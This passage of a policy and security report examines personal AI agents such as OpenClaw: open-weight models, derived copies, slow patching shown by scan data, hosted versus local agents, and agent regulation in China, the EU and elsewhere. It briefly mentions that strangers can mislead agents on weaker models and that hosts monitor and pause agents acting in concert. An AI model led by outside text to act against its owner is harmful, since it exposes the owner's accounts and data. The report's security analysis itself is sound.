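An owner can also download a model and run it on their own computer, where the provider can't see what the agent does or cut it off. The News International reports that most Chinese AI labs release their models this way, as "open weight" models that anyone can use without restrictions. It also reports that China's commerce ministry has discussed limiting foreigners' access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Such a limit could affect future models, but copies already downloaded would keep working.

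A home computer usually can't run the strongest models, which OpenClaw's developers recommend. An owner who switches from a provider to a home model for privacy may therefore end up with an agent that strangers can mislead more easily.

Modified copies of OpenClaw cause problems mainly for the software project. *ASTELD*, by Li and colleagues, compares agent programs along six features and classifies more than 50 derived from OpenClaw. Fortune names Tencent's WorkBuddy, MiniMax's MaxClaw and Moonshot's Kimi Claw among the Chinese ones. When OpenClaw fixes a flaw in code that a copy still uses, the copy's maker has to adopt the fix, and an abandoned copy may never get it. Modifications can also make the program safer, and *ASTELD* reports that many of them concerned security.

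The variety also makes bans harder to write. An order against "OpenClaw" might not cover WorkBuddy. China's national committee for information security standards avoided this problem by applying its March 31 draft guidelines to "openclaw-type" agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity standard practice guidelines for deployment and use of openclaw-type intelligent agents* (2026).

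### How quickly owners update

The OpenClaw project can fix a flaw within a day, as it did with the password guessing attack, but owners have to install the new version themselves unless they have turned on automatic installation. OpenClaw's *Automatic updates* explains that with this setting on, the gateway waits for running work to finish, counts down one minute and updates. If the agent is still busy after 15 minutes, the gateway updates anyway.

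Several kinds of installation don't benefit from this. A gateway that the owner starts by hand in a terminal can only show a notice that an update exists. The long-term version never updates itself. An owner can also switch off the update check, which removes both the notices and the usage statistics, so the project can no longer see the installation.

The best available evidence on update speed comes from SecurityScorecard's scan of exposed gateways, published on February 9, 2026. OpenClaw's control page carries the name of the project, so the scan could tell roughly how old each installation was. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* gives the shares:

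| Name on the control page | When the project dropped the name | Share of exposed gateways |
|---|---|---|
| Clawdbot | January 27 | 39.5% |
| Moltbot | January 30 | 38.5% |
| OpenClaw | Still in use | 22.0% |

About 78% of these gateways were apparently running versions more than ten days old, so they probably lacked the January 30 fix for the link that leaked the owner's token. The Moltbot share is surprisingly large, given that the project used that name for only three days. Many of these owners probably installed the program during the rush of late January and never updated it, although the name on the page may also have changed later than the project's name did.

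Even ten days can give attackers enough time. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) cites a study of open-source software in which 23% of exploits appeared within a week and half within a month, presumably counted from the flaw's public disclosure.

SecurityScorecard flagged 35.4% of the gateways as open to takeover, far fewer than the 78% with an old name. It may have flagged only those it could match to a particular flaw. It also notes that exposure to a flaw normally shrinks after a fix, but the number of exposed OpenClaw gateways kept growing. It attributes the growth to new users, so the trend doesn't show whether existing owners updated. Exposed gateways are also an unusual group, and some are probably forgotten test servers. Nobody seems to have published update rates for ordinary home installations.

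There is a longer record for Bitcoin's Lightning Network, a payment system whose participants run their own software. *Who Patches the Lightning Network?* (2026) used messages that the programs exchange publicly to work out which version each participant was running. In August 2026, Lightning Labs, which makes one of the programs, disclosed a batch of flaws that it had already fixed. Two months later, 71% of the installations that were vulnerable on the day of the disclosure remained so, although the people running them had money at stake. By October, the makers of another Lightning program were reporting attacks on installations without the fixes.

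The disclosure produced no detectable increase in updates. Releases from companies that package the software and send a new version to all their users at once had much more effect. The 48 hours after these releases made up 4.4% of the time studied but contained 17% of the updates to Lightning Labs' program, nearly four times what an even spread would give. The comparison with OpenClaw isn't exact, because Lightning's disclosures came long after the fixes and may have reached mostly people who had ignored earlier releases. Still, it suggests that OpenClaw would achieve more by turning on automatic updates than by publishing more warnings.

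Warnings are already too frequent for an owner to follow. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) counted 602 OpenClaw advisories by May 15, 2026. That is 132 more than Suwansathit and colleagues had counted a month earlier, an increase of more than four a day.

For most owners, running an old version with publicly described flaws is probably more dangerous than updating automatically. But a new version can break a working setup and may be difficult to undo, as version 2.0 was. An automatic updater also lets anyone who takes over the project's releases put code on every machine that uses it. OpenClaw could turn on automatic security fixes by default and leave larger changes to the owner.

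### Agents that a company hosts

Personal agents from large companies avoid the update problem. OpenAI launched Dots in September 2026, and Fortune reported in December that subscribers paying $20 a month could now use them. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Muse, a competing agent.

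A company that hosts all its agents can fix a flaw for every user at once. It can compare activity across accounts, notice that thousands of agents have started sending the same message, and pause them. It also employs people to monitor the agents at night. A hosted agent normally can't read the user's disk, so an attacker who tricks it gets only what is in the connected accounts, which for many people include email.

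The same arrangement means that one mistake can affect every user. On a smaller scale, Moltbook's open database exposed every agent's token at once, but the site's team could also close it for everyone. An attacker using the flaw in OpenClaw's control page had to reach each owner separately, but each owner also had to install the fix. OpenAI and Meta have far better security staff than Moltbook had, but they also hold access to far more valuable accounts.

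People have reasons besides the fear of a leak to run agents locally. A personal agent may learn about its owner's health, debts, quarrels and political views, and remember them for years. If a company stores this information for millions of people, its employees may be able to read it, a court or government can demand it, and a later buyer may use it differently. A lawyer with confidential files or a journalist with sources in danger may reasonably run an agent locally, accepting more risk from criminals, to keep a company or government from having everything in one place.

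Local agents also make their owners less dependent on any one company. A company that hosts an agent decides which tasks it may perform, which countries may use it, what it costs and when to shut it down. An OpenClaw owner who loses access to one model can connect another and keep the same files, memories and skills. The dispute over Claude in China and Beijing's talks about limiting foreign access to Chinese models show that owners can lose access for political reasons. Outsiders can also inspect OpenClaw's code, which is how they found hundreds of flaws. Users of a hosted agent mostly have to trust what the company says about its security.

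Most local agents are only partly private. Unless the owner runs the model at home, the model's provider receives every document the agent reads. A local agent is still somewhat more private than a hosted one, because the provider doesn't receive files the agent never opens and the owner can change providers. But local agents have weak protection against theft by default, so keeping files on the owner's own disk doesn't ensure that they stay private.

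For someone who won't maintain the software, a hosted agent is probably safer against strangers. A local agent is better for someone who distrusts the hosting company or its government more than strangers, provided they keep the agent up to date and restrict its access. A local agent could in principle be well protected by default, but Li and colleagues found that none of the eight agent platforms they evaluated both ran on the user's own machine and had security that would satisfy a large company. OpenClaw Enterprise, announced later, aims to offer both to organizations that have staff to run it, but private owners have no equivalent.

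### Official rules and standards

China has done the most official work specifically on agents. On May 8, 2026, three government bodies published a framework, translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*. Under the framework, developers should distinguish decisions only the user may make, decisions that need the user's authorization, and decisions the agent may make alone. The user must keep the final say. If developers followed this, an agent might book a restaurant table by itself but would have to ask the user before opening an account on a dating site.

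Under the framework, regulators decide which uses of agents to permit in sensitive sectors, which in practice probably include finance and health care, and can require filing, testing and recalls. For everyday entertainment and office work, the framework relies on self-assessment, reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation. An OpenClaw agent on a home computer would normally fall into this second group. The framework gives the agent's owner no specific duty, and it can't be enforced against a volunteer who publishes a modified copy abroad. A recall wouldn't work well either, since nobody can collect the copies, and in practice owners would only get another notice to update.

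Later Chinese measures follow the same approach. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published in September, sets out principles, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). In November, 20 organizations including Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi signed a voluntary pact on security, user protection and establishing trust between agents, ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) reports. The pact could help private owners if Tencent and Alibaba apply it to the versions of OpenClaw they distribute.

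Elsewhere, authorities have mostly issued warnings. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026) refers readers to a government case study on deploying the program responsibly. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner published a statement about the risks to personal data, which the university CUHK passed on to its staff and students. Techzine reports that Belgium's cybersecurity center warned about critical flaws in OpenClaw. In the United States, the standards agency NIST started an initiative on voluntary agent standards in February 2026. Its early work on agent identity covers agents that companies deploy.

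The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has more force, but it applies to software suppliers. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. From December 2027, they must also turn on automatic security updates by default where applicable. A company that sells an OpenClaw-based agent in Europe would have to comply. Free software that nobody supplies commercially is largely exempt, and foundations that support free software have lighter duties than manufacturers. The Act may therefore never change the default in OpenClaw itself.

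European data protection law also exempts purely personal or household activities, so a private owner whose agent leaks a friend's address generally has no duty to report it. The exemption may not cover an owner whose agent writes about friends on a public forum, because the EU's highest court decided in 2003 that publishing other people's data on an open website is not a household activity. But a data protection authority could act only if it heard about the post, and the owner may not know that the post exists.

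Identity rules might reach private agents indirectly. In June 2026, China published a national standard for connecting agents, with a common system of digital identities. *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) reports that the standard has seven parts and that the government wants it to encourage companies to adopt agents. The May framework also proposes a registry that would record each agent's developer, abilities and method of deployment. A shop or bank could refuse any agent without a registered identity, which would give even people who run agents at home a reason to register them. The shop or bank could also block a misbehaving agent without locking out its owner.

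A registry would work only for agents that identify themselves. An agent that uses its owner's browser and logged-in accounts looks much like the owner to a website. A registry would also record who owns each agent, so people who run agents at home for privacy would have good reason not to sign up.
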